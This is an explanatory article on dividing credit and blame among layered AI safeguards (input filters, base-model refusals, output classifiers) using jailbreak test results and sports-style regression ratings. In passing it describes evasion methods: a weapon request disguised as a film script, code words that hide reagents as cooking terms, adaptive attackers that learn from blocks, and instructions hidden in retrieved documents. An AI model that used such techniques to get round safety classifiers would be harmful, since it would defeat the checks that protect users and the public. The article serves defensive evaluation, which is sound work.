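# Using pass-fail attack results to divide credit and blame among layered AI defenses

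## Layered defenses and what a pass-fail result records

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually protect it with several safeguards, because the model's own training to decline harmful requests sometimes fails. Engineers call this defense in depth. To measure it, testers send the protected system harmful requests, often in disguise, and count how many get a harmful answer. That count measures the system as a whole, but not how much credit each safeguard deserves for failed attacks or how much blame for successful ones. One way to estimate each safeguard's share from pass-fail results is to borrow a regression method that sports analysts use to rate players from team results.

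Each safeguard is a component of the defense, and so is the language model, since it can refuse on its own. The components that protect one system form a stack. A configuration specifies which model is used and which other components are on.

### One request through a stack

Suppose a user wants instructions for making a nerve agent and disguises the request as a scene for a film script. The request first goes to the input filter, a detector that can block it before the model answers. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal description, in which the filter assigns the text a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold set by the developer, the user gets an empty reply and the language model never receives the request.

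If the score stays below the threshold, the request goes to the base model, which is the language model itself, including the refusals it learned in safety training. The request arrives with the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The base model may decline, write a harmless scene, or write the scene with a working recipe in it. In the last case, the output classifier is the only component left. It scores the answer before the user can read it and blocks the answer if that score is too high.

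One block anywhere is enough to stop the attack, so every component on the route holds a veto, with the exception of the system prompt, which works only by making the base model more or less likely to refuse. The stack therefore has four components and three places where an attack can stop. In symbols,

Y = I × M × O

where I is 1 if the input filter lets the request through, M is 1 if the base model, under its system prompt, writes a harmful answer, and O is 1 if the output classifier lets that answer through. Each is 0 otherwise. Y is 1 only when all three are 1.

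Commercial stacks loosely follow this plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor around a model that OpenAI trained to refuse disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation for those topics. It passes anything it flags to a second model, which reasons about the content and blocks responses that fall in a high-risk category. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If these classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer midway while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists offline detection, which may matter a good deal for safety but finds abusive users after the event, so it cannot change the result of the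 attempt that triggered it.

Anthropic sells one set of model weights in two configurations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the public version and Mythos as the one with looser safeguards for vetted users. For cybersecurity, a probe on Fable's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer, though a weaker one.

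Other departures from the textbook layout make it harder to say where one component ends. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam, it can add instructions to the system prompt, so it steers the base model rather than blocking the request. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes merging separate input and output classifiers into one that scores each answer alongside the request. The company did this to catch attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looks harmful alone. For example, a user and the model might agree that "food flavorings" will stand for chemical reagents, so that the answer seems to be about cooking.

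### The terms of an attack test

An attack attempt is one try at getting a harmful answer out of a stack. Testers normally start from a list of behaviors, each a single harmful request, and write many attack prompts for each one. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used 264 such requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They sent every request to eight systems in its plain form and again after transforming it with a jailbreak technique. A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get around a system's safeguards.

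A breach is an attempt that gets a harmful answer out of the whole stack. Analysts code a breach as 1 and every other outcome as 0. A grader, which can be a person or a model, decides which answers qualify, but there is no agreed standard for doing so. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt to respond, and still others require that the answer fulfill the harmful purpose. McKenzie and colleagues counted only answers that their grader, a language model, rated maximally harmful. The same transcripts can produce quite different totals under these rules, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

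The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a breach, but published figures often use a different denominator. In McKenzie and colleagues' baseline tests, an attack counts as successful against a request if any of its repeated tries succeeds, and one of their methods makes 40 tries. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the rate per attempt would be 2% and the rate per request about 55%. OpenAI reports its hardest jailbreak test in a similar way, counting the model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n.

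Pass-fail results also depend heavily on whether the attacker can learn. OpenAI's static test is a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI notes, those earlier models naturally do worse on it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular defense it faces. In Anthropic's automated version, an attacking model can call the protected system up to 400 times, gets feedback whenever a safeguard blocks it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.

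A stack that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Testers therefore also count false refusals, which are harmless requests that the stack fails to answer. Comparing two filters' attack success rates is nearly meaningless unless their false refusal rates are similar, so McKenzie and colleagues tuned all of their stacks to refuse 15% of harmless queries. They concede that this rate is far too high for most real uses and favors the defender.

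### Odds, log-odds and regression

The probability of a breach, p, ranges from 0 to 1. The odds of a breach are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.25, or one breach for every four failed attacks. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when p is 0.5, negative when p is lower, and positive when p is higher. Because it has no upper or lower limit, effects can add up on the log-odds scale without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

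Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 give a worked case. The company sent the model plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with the production classifiers off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, 99.53% were. Harmful responses thus fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a drop of just under five percentage points. In log-odds that is a move from −2.88 to −5.36, or 2.48 downward, which means that the odds shrank by a factor of about twelve. The same move of 2.48 from an even chance would take the rate from 50% to roughly 8%, a drop of 42 points. Which description of the system prompt's effect is the natural one depends on the use, and any estimate of a component's contribution has to come with its scale. (The improvement had a small price: false refusals rose from zero to 0.34%.)

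Regression is a way of fitting an equation to many recorded cases so that it predicts an outcome from facts about each case. Every fact gets a number, its coefficient, and the fitting procedure picks the coefficients that best match the recorded outcomes. Logistic regression is the variety for outcomes with only two values, such as breach or no breach. It adds its coefficients on the log-odds scale:

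log-odds of a breach = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 when the corresponding component is on and 0 when it is off, and b₀ is the log-odds with all of them off. If the equation were fitted to Anthropic's two rates, b₀ would be −2.88 and the coefficient for the system prompt would be −2.48. Regression is useful when many components vary at once, but it isn't needed to compare two configurations that differ in one component.

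### What one result leaves out

Because Y is 1 only if I, M and O are all 1, a single breach shows that the input filter passed the request, the base model complied despite its system prompt, and the output classifier passed the answer.

A failed attempt establishes far less than a successful one. Three stopping points that can each pass or stop an attack make eight combinations, and seven of them give Y = 0. Perhaps only the input filter would have stopped the film-script request, or perhaps all three would have. Running the defenses in sequence never fills in the missing results because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, a block at the input hides whether the request would have got past the model or the output classifier. When the base model refuses, the output classifier has no harmful answer to score, so what it would have done depends on which harmful answer one imagines.

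Some attacks fail even though no defense stopped them. Three of the eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests in plain words. Those systems may have been robust to the jailbreaks, or the prompts may have disguised the requests so heavily that the models couldn't understand them. Pass-fail scoring records a 0 in either case.

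Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how misleading a defense's overall result can be about which layer refused a request. They rendered harmful requests as pictures of text and sent them to the same model behind each of two input filters, one that could process images and one that could process only text. With the image-capable filter in place, the system refused 100 of 100 requests, and the filter accounted for 99 of those refusals. With the text-only filter, the system still refused 91 of 100, but all 91 refusals came from the base model because the pictures never reached the filter.

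Collecting more pass-fail results does not show how much each layer contributes. Suppose a stack's input filter passes half of all attacks, its base model produces harmful answers to a fifth of those, and its output classifier passes a tenth of the harmful answers. The attack success rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. If the input filter instead passed a tenth and the output classifier half, the rate would still be 1%. A million attempts against either stack would measure that rate very precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty about each layer's contribution. An engineer with a budget for one repair would need to know this, because the component to fix differs between the two stacks.

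Developers can often tell which component blocked an attack, since they may keep records of this, but outsiders usually cannot. Maple and colleagues tested every system only through its prompt interface, without access to system prompts or the workings of any safety classifier. A regulator or a customer comparing products will often have the same limited access.

### Why the split matters to a developer

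The most pressing use of dividing credit and blame among layers is deciding which one to repair. After a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic could have retrained the base model instead, or done both. OpenAI focused on the system-level classifiers for GPT-5.6 and then on the base model for GPT-6 Astra, which refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain for one component, but it doesn't show how many breaches of the full stack the new model prevents, because the classifiers may already have been catching many of the requests that the older model answered.

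Components also add computing costs and can frustrate users with refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers raised computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and cites both figures as limits on that generation's practical use. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Whether a change like that is easy to defend or reckless depends on whether the base model would have refused most of the dangerous requests without the blocks.

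The same issue arises most clearly when deciding whether to retire a component altogether. An input filter may block thousands of attacks a day and still add almost no protection if the base model would have refused nearly all of them. Pass-fail results from a stack with every component on cannot show this, however many there are. Results from different configurations, with the filter on in some and off in others, can begin to show it.

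## What credit and blame can mean in a stack

A component's contribution is the change in breaches associated with adding or removing it, measured on a stated scale and against a stated comparison. Most disagreement about credit is over which comparison to use. An analyst can add a system prompt to an otherwise unprotected model and count how many breaches disappear, or remove the prompt from a complete stack and count how many appear. In the example that follows, the two counts differ by a factor of twenty.

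### A stack with four components

Suppose that attacks breach a bare model, one with no other component switched on, on 0.50 of attempts. A system prompt multiplies the breach rate by 0.8, an input filter multiplies it by 0.2 and an output classifier by 0.25. With everything on, the rate is

0.50 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02

The three additions have removed 0.48 between them, and the problem is how to divide that up.

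The three defenses can be on or off in eight combinations. The prompt alone brings the rate down to 0.40, the filter alone to 0.10 and the classifier alone to 0.125. The prompt and filter together bring it down to 0.08, the prompt and classifier to 0.10, and the filter and classifier to 0.025.

Multiplying rates like this assumes that the components miss attacks independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the breach rate of two safeguards as the product of their separate rates plus a term that depends on the correlation between their misses, so multiplication alone is correct only when that correlation is zero. Real components often interact, but the definitions of contribution give different results even when they don't.

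### Adding a component first or removing it last

The prompt cuts the breach rate by 0.10 when added alone to the bare model, the filter by 0.40 and the classifier by 0.375. These figures sum to 0.875, which is nearly twice the 0.48 of credit available and more than the bare model's breach rate. The sum is too high because the filter and the classifier would stop many of the same attacks, and each gets full credit for them.

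Removing one component at a time from the full stack has the opposite problem, because it assigns too little credit. Removing the prompt raises the attack success rate by 0.005, removing the filter raises it by 0.08, and removing the classifier raises it by 0.06, a total of only 0.145. If two components would each have stopped an attack, the attack still fails when only one of them is removed, so neither gets credit for stopping it.

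The right figure depends on the decision being made. A developer who has a bare model and can add only one safeguard should compare the effects of adding each alone. A team that wants to retire a component should look at the effect of removing it. Deleting this prompt would let through 5 more breaches per 1,000 attempts, whatever the prompt might have achieved by itself. But each removal effect applies only if the other components stay in place. Removing both the filter and the classifier would raise the breach rate by 0.38, from 0.02 to 0.40, although their separate removal effects sum to only 0.14.

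A test of a real defense shows that the choice of definition can even reverse a ranking. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that look up documents before answering. Attackers can exploit these chatbots by hiding instructions in the user's message or in a document. One layer of the defense screens the user's input, another stops retrieved documents from overriding the operator's instructions, and the last checks the output. The researchers measured attack success for all eight combinations of layers, from 71.4% with none to 11.3% with all three.

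On its own, input screening cut attack success by 27.2 points, and the document layer cut it by 19.6. Removing input screening from the full stack raised attack success by 11.1 points, while removing the document layer raised it by 15.4. So input screening is the better of the two to install first, but also the better one to drop from the full stack. This is probably because input screening overlaps more with the output check. With that check already on, adding input screening cut attack success by only 11.9 points, while adding the document layer cut it by 16.2.

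These numbers need some caution because the attacks did not adapt to the defense. The full stack also has a lower false refusal rate (4.8%) than input screening alone (5.1%), which is hard to explain when the layers can only add blocks.

### Averaging over every order

A natural compromise is to build the stack one component at a time and credit each component with the drop it causes when added. The credits always sum to 0.48, but how they are split depends on the order. If the prompt is added first, then the filter, then the classifier, their credits are 0.10, 0.32 and 0.06. In the reverse order, the classifier gets 0.375, the filter 0.10 and the prompt 0.005.

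Epidemiologists have the same difficulty in dividing a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* recounts a case in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%. Taking smoking first leaves 10.0% for dust. One remedy is to average over every possible order, and game theorists call the result the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a stack of n removable components, the value of component i is

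φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ r(S) − r(S with i) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other components, including the empty set, |S| is the number of components in S, and r is the breach rate. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three components, that share is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 when it follows one particular component, and 1/3 when it comes last. For the input filter,

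(1/3 × 0.40) + (1/6 × 0.32) + (1/6 × 0.10) + (1/3 × 0.08) = 0.23

The same calculation gives 0.0425 for the prompt and 0.2075 for the classifier, and the three values sum to 0.48.

Counting attacks makes the formula less mysterious. Of 1,000 attempts, 500 would breach the bare model. If the components act independently, those 500 divide according to which components would stop them:

| Components that would stop the attack | Attacks |
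|---|---|
| Filter and classifier | 240 |
| Filter only | 80 |
| Classifier only | 60 |
| Prompt, filter and classifier | 60 |
| Prompt and filter | 20 |
| Prompt and classifier | 15 |
| Prompt only | 5 |
| None, so the attack is a breach | 20 |

The filter gets credit for all 400 attacks it would stop if we test it alone, but only for the 80 that nothing else would stop if we measure the effect of removing it from the full stack. The Shapley value splits the credit for each stopped attack equally among the components that would have stopped it, so the filter gets 80 + 240/2 + 20/2 + 60/3, or 230.

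The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions at once. The credits sum to the total, interchangeable components get equal credit, a component that never changes anything gets none, and credits from separate tests add up when an analyst pools the tests. It therefore suits dividing a fixed total, for example when several teams each own a component and a company wants to report what each team has achieved. The number of possible orders of the components grows quickly, from 6 with three components to more than 3.6 million with ten, but an analyst can sample them. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* suggests at least 1,000 random orders for the equivalent calculation in epidemiology.

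A defense's Shapley value is a poor guide to the effect of any particular change, because it is an average over orders and may match no change that anyone could make. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports tests of every combination of three defenses in a system that answers questions about UK building rules from documents, some of them deliberately falsified for the tests. The tests measured the share of correct answers rather than breaches. Filtering documents by their origin raised that share by 0.435 on its own, and by 0.394 alongside a check on the system's graph of facts. When the system also checked its generated answers, filtering added only 0.148, or 0.097 with the graph check on as well, largely because the answer check refused most questions. The filter's Shapley value works out to about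 0.27, but none of its four measured effects lies between 0.15 and 0.39.

A developer designing a stack from scratch should compare whole stacks where possible, instead of combining the components with the best individual scores. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three definitions on sets of attacks used as safety-training data, but the logic carries over to defenses. In 90 simulated problems with 20 candidates each, the study picked the top candidates under each definition and measured how far they closed the gap between an average random set and the best possible one. For a single pick, ranking by the effect of adding each candidate alone closed 100% of the gap, by definition, against 65% for the Shapley value and 34% for removal. For nine picks, adding alone fell to 32%, while removal reached 64% and the Shapley value 69%. A search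 that repeatedly added whichever candidate helped most, given those already chosen, closed 83%.

### Contributions on a logarithmic scale

In the four-component example, order matters only because the analyst is subtracting rates. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

ln r = ln 0.50 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.25

On a natural log scale, the prompt contributes −0.22, the filter −1.61 and the classifier −1.39, for a total of −3.22. Each layer's contribution is the same whether we measure it by adding the layer to the bare model, removing it from the full stack, or averaging over all orders. For example, the filter cuts the attack success rate from 0.50 to 0.10 on the bare model, and from 0.10 to 0.02 when the other layers are on. The differences are 0.40 and 0.08, but in both cases the filter divides the rate by five.

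A logarithmic contribution therefore helps a developer predict the breach rate of an untested combination, provided the components act independently. It does not measure how much harm a component prevents. The prompt's contribution of −0.22 corresponds to 100 fewer breaches per 1,000 attempts on the bare model, but only 5 fewer in the full stack.

The log-odds scale of logistic regression is close to this one but not identical. The prompt lowers the log-odds by 0.41 on the bare model and by 0.23 in the full stack, so even independent components do not have constant effects on that scale. The two scales nearly agree when breaches are rare, because the odds and the probability are almost equal.

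Whether components do more together than separately can also depend on the scale. Ahmed and colleagues write of their three layers that "their combined effect exceeds the sum of individual contributions". This is false in percentage points, since the separate reductions sum to 79.6 and the combined reduction is 60.1. But it is true on the logarithmic scale, because multiplying the three separate effects gives a predicted attack success rate of 17.3%, and the full stack's actual rate was lower, at 11.3%.

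On the logarithmic view, halving any one factor halves the breach rate, whether the filter misses 10% of attacks instead of 20% or the classifier passes 12.5% of harmful answers instead of 25%. The best component to repair is therefore the one whose factor is easiest to halve. That may well be the weakest, which has more obvious faults to fix, but dividing up past credit doesn't measure how easy a component is to improve.

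### Blame for a breach and credit for a block

After a serious incident, people usually want to know what went wrong in that one attack, and an average over thousands of attacks does little to explain it. Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from this test and shows where it fails.

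The but-for test is easy to apply to a breach. A block by the input filter, the base model or the output classifier would have prevented the harm, so each one's failure to block is a but-for cause. The test is harder to apply to a successful block, which may be overdetermined. If the filter and the classifier would each have stopped the attack, it would still have failed if either one alone had been missing.

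In a standard philosophical example with the same structure, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. According to *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), if the forest burns only when both happen, each is a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1. If either is enough, neither is a but-for cause on its own, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. A breach resembles the first case, and an overdetermined block resembles the second.

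The fractions come from a definition in *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern). A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. In an election won 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any one vote matters, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) says this matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. If k components would each have stopped an attack, k − 1 of them must fail before the remaining one matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/k, which is the equal split in the table of 500 attacks. So if every component is a pure veto and the order in which they run doesn't matter, a component's Shapley value is its total responsibility for all the breaches prevented.

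Blame cannot be divided in the same way as credit. The filter, the base model and the classifier are each fully responsible for all 20 breaches in the example, and they would still be equally responsible if one of them caught 99% of attacks and another caught 1%. Responsibility for breaches therefore cannot be used to rank the components, but it suits an incident review, which needs a list of every place where a fix would have stopped the attack.

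Timing complicates the credit for blocks. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but Chockler and Halpern assign Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy none. An input filter is like Suzy because it acts first. The classifier never receives the 240 attacks that only it and the filter would stop, so it gets no credit for them if timing counts.

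Counting which component blocked each attack has the same bias toward early components. Zhang and colleagues warn that a filter's share of refusals does not measure the harm it prevents. In four tests they ran on disguised text requests, a filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests. Harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20 per 100 compared with the same model unfiltered, because many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway.

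Outsiders who see only that an attack failed can still estimate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected responsibility, given what someone knows. If ten marksmen fire and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet, the one who has it bears full responsibility for the death, but each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. The same averaging works for credit. If the stack has stopped an attack that would have breached the bare model, the filter's expected responsibility is 230/480, or 48%.

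### The reference model, and what "off" means

A developer can judge a filter by switching it off, but the base model is better compared with a reference model in the same position. Without a model there would be no answers and so no breaches, so by that comparison every model, however careful, would be to blame for every breach of its stack. Sports ratings similarly compare a player with a replacement, an ordinary player the team could readily get, because a team cannot leave the place empty.

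Suppose attacks breach the bare reference model on 0.75 of attempts. Compared with that reference, the base model in the example prevents 0.25 breaches per attempt on its own. Behind the other three components, the breach rate would be 0.03 with the reference model and is 0.02 with the base model, so the base model prevents only 0.01. A figure for a base model means little unless the reference model is stated, because against a reference with a bare rate of 0.40, the same base model's contribution would be negative.

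The natural reference for an upgrade is the model already in use. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-6 Astra's refusals with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A much less capable model is a bad reference because it may lack the knowledge to give harmful answers. A more capable model would then look worse in comparison, even if it refused more often.

Even when a component can be switched off, measuring its contribution requires choosing what happens to the requests it would have handled. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, surveyed 19 layered defenses and found that for 16 of them, contributions were measured by removing or isolating parts. They then tested this practice on their own gateway, which screens an AI agent's calls to outside tools and sends borderline inputs to a classifier. Across 25,000 prompts, switching off the classifier changed 674 decisions if the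 gateway let borderline inputs continue as allowed requests. It changed 135 if those inputs stayed unresolved, which usually meant a block, and 12 if the gateway treated a missing verdict as malicious.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend keeping the component in place and replacing its verdict with a constant. Always answering "malicious" and always answering "benign" led to different outcomes for only 152 prompts, so no classifier in that position could affect more than those. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have done better than always answering "malicious".

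## How sports analysts rate players from team results

Basketball and hockey teams change their lineups during a game, and the score shows only what each lineup achieved together. Since the early 2000s, analysts have used regression to estimate each player's contribution from these scores. A developer with pass-fail results from several configurations has much the same task, with components as the players and configurations as the lineups. The first sports ratings failed in ways that a developer could easily repeat when rating components.

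### Raw plus-minus

Hockey has rated players for more than fifty years by plus-minus, the number of goals a player's team scores while the player is on the ice minus the number it concedes. Gramacy, Taddy and Tian (2015), in *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression*, give the example of Duncan Keith, who was on the ice for eight Chicago goals and four Boston goals in the 2013 championship final, for a plus-minus of +4. They then imagine that the three of them, who are very bad at hockey, join Chicago and always play alongside Keith. Keith's plus-minus would fall and theirs would be far better than they deserved, although nobody's ability had changed.

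The equivalent mistake with stacks would be to judge a system prompt by the attack success rates of all the stacks that include it. A useless prompt would look excellent if developers only used it with a strong input filter.

### Adjusted plus-minus

Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, published a remedy for basketball, modeled on a private system that the Dallas Mavericks reportedly paid more than $100,000 a year to use. Rosenbaum cut two seasons into stretches of play without substitutions, more than 60,000 a season, and calculated the home team's scoring margin per 100 possessions in each. (A possession is one team's turn with the ball.) The regression is

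margin = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

where each x stands for one player. It is +1 if that player is on the floor for the home team, −1 if on the floor for the away team, and 0 otherwise. The constant b₀ absorbs home advantage. A player's coefficient is the change in margin we would expect if that player replaced a reference player while the other nine stayed the same. This is adjusted plus-minus.

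*Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) illustrates the method with an invented ten-minute game. One team has five players, A to E, and fields three at a time. The example leaves out the opponents, so each x is 1 or 0.

| Lineup | Minutes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | +3 |
| A, B, D | 3 | +2 |
| C, D, E | 2 | −1 |
| B, D, E | 1 | −2 |
| A, B, E | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors, a method called least squares. With five lineups and five players, it can fit every margin exactly, so the ratings of A, B and C must add up to 3, those of A, B and D to 2, and so on. The table compares the solution with raw plus-minus and with ratings from a method called ridge regression.

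| Player | Raw plus-minus | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 2 | 1.64 |
| B | +3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | +2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| E | −3 | −2 | −1.78 |

B has the second-best raw plus-minus but a least-squares rating of zero, because B did well only when playing with A. Little evidence supports this correction. A never plays without B, and B plays without A for only one minute, which the team loses by 2 points. If the team had lost that minute by 1 point instead, least squares would have rated A and B equally, at 1 each.

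### Why least squares is unstable

In matrix form, X has a row for each stretch of play and a column for each player, and y is the list of margins. The least-squares ratings are

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

When two players nearly always appear together, their columns in X are almost identical, a problem called collinearity. XᵀX is then close to having no inverse, so small changes in the margins produce large changes in the ratings. If two players always appear together, the equation has no unique solution.

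Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, gives the example of Henrik and Daniel Sedin, identical twins who almost always played together for Vancouver. Sharing most of their ice time can distort two players' ratings, as happened with Pavel Datsyuk and Nicklas Lidstrom of Detroit. Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time, when the other team is short of players, with Lidstrom. Least squares rated Lidstrom's power-play offense at nearly 4 goals per 60 minutes above average and Datsyuk's below average, and hardly anyone who followed hockey would have believed either figure.

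Players with little playing time are hard to rate even without collinearity, because a few lucky minutes can dominate their record. Rosenbaum pooled everyone with under 250 minutes into one reference group, and some of the ratings were still odd. Kevin Garnett, a star, ranked first at 19.3 points per 100 possessions above average, but the top 20 also included six little-known players whose standard errors ranged from 4.3 to 6.3 points. Rosenbaum called the ratings "quite noisy".

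### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression adds a cost for large ratings. It minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where λ (lambda) is a number that the analyst chooses. The solution is

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λ to each diagonal entry of XᵀX guarantees that the inverse exists. With λ at 0 the formula gives least squares, and as λ grows it pulls every rating toward zero.

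Ridge regression shrinks ratings most for players with few possessions. Suppose we already know everyone else's rating and, after adjusting for those ratings, a player's team has outscored its opponents by 6 points per 100 possessions. Least squares gives the player a rating of 6, no matter how few possessions the player has. If we weight each stretch by its possessions, ridge gives 6 × N/(N + λ), where N is the player's total possessions and λ is the penalty. With λ at 2,000, a player with 2,000 possessions gets a rating of 3, and one with 200 gets 0.55.

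In Josephs and Upton's game, the ridge ratings correspond to a λ of about one third, with the lineups weighted by minutes. The extra point that moved A's and B's ratings by a full point each under least squares moves them by about half a point each under ridge. Ridge also introduces bias, because it understates the effect of any player who is far from average. It can rate players who always appear together, but the penalty, not the data, determines how they share the credit.

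The ridge penalty has a Bayesian justification. A Bayesian analyst would get the same ratings by assuming, before seeing any games, that players' true ratings follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, gives the penalty's strength as λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the random noise in scoring and τ² is the variance of the assumed distribution of ratings. λ should therefore be larger when results are noisier or when the analyst believes players differ less.

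A rating near zero can therefore mean either that a player is average or that there is too little data to rate the player. Jacobs reconstructed 2,179 games from old broadcasts and found that players with fewer than about 500 possessions had ratings close to zero, with 95% intervals of roughly −5.7 to +5.7. Those intervals come from the prior assumption and contain almost no information about the players.

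The assumption also needs more thought for components than for players. In basketball, a rating of zero means an average player, which is a reasonable guess about a player you know nothing about. If a component is either on or off, zero means it does nothing, which is a pessimistic guess about a filter that has already done well when tested alone.

### Choosing λ and testing the ratings

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, brought ridge regression to basketball ratings and tested whether it helped. Sill set aside the games of March and April 2009 and chose λ by cross-validation on that season's games through February. This meant dividing those games into ten parts, fitting the ratings on nine, predicting the tenth, and repeating until each part had been predicted. The best λ is the one with the smallest average prediction error.

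The final test was to predict the margins of the March and April games, given who was on the floor at each moment.

| Method | Seasons of data | Typical error, in points | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average home margin | – | 12.58 | 0% |
| Least squares | 1 | 12.76 | Below 0% |
| Least squares | 3 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge | 1 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge | 3 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

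With one season of data, least-squares ratings were worse than no ratings at all. Ridge regression did better with one season than least squares did with three. It also changed how players ranked, moving Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd.

Two months of one season is a small test, but the result has held up. Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Dummy RAPM*, used ridge ratings to predict March and April games in 16 seasons and explained 17.3% of the variance on average. (RAPM, short for regularized adjusted plus-minus, is the usual name for ratings of this kind.)

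But a model can predict results well and still rate individual players wrongly. If it overrates one of two teammates who always play together and underrates the other by the same amount, its predictions for the pair don't change. The ratings also depend on λ, so anyone who reports them should report λ too, as Stanford's *Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* points out.

### When the outcome is binary

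A scoring margin can take many values, but an attack attempt either ends in a breach or doesn't. Hockey is a closer model than basketball because goals are rare and analysts can treat each one as a binary event. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2013), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, took all 18,154 goals scored at even strength (with neither team short of players) in four regular seasons of the National Hockey League. Each goal is one row of data, and the outcome is which team scored it. If q is the probability that it was the home team, the model is

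log[q/(1 − q)] = team terms + (sum of b for the six home players) − (sum of b for the six away players)

A player's coefficient b is on the log-odds scale, so e^b multiplies the odds that a goal was for the player's team rather than against it. For example, a player with a b of 0.29 raises those odds by a third.

Of the more than a million possible pairs among the 1,467 players, only about 27,000 were ever on the ice together for a goal. Ordinary logistic regression ran for half an hour and ended in numerical errors. Adding players to the model one at a time took hours and found only three who mattered.

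The researchers therefore applied a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the square of a coefficient, to the 30 team terms. They applied a lasso penalty, which is proportional to a coefficient's absolute size, to the player terms. A ridge penalty's pull weakens as a coefficient approaches zero, so the coefficient almost never reaches zero. The lasso's pull stays constant, so a player's coefficient ends up at exactly zero unless there is strong evidence either way. This suits an analyst who wants a short list of players who stand out.

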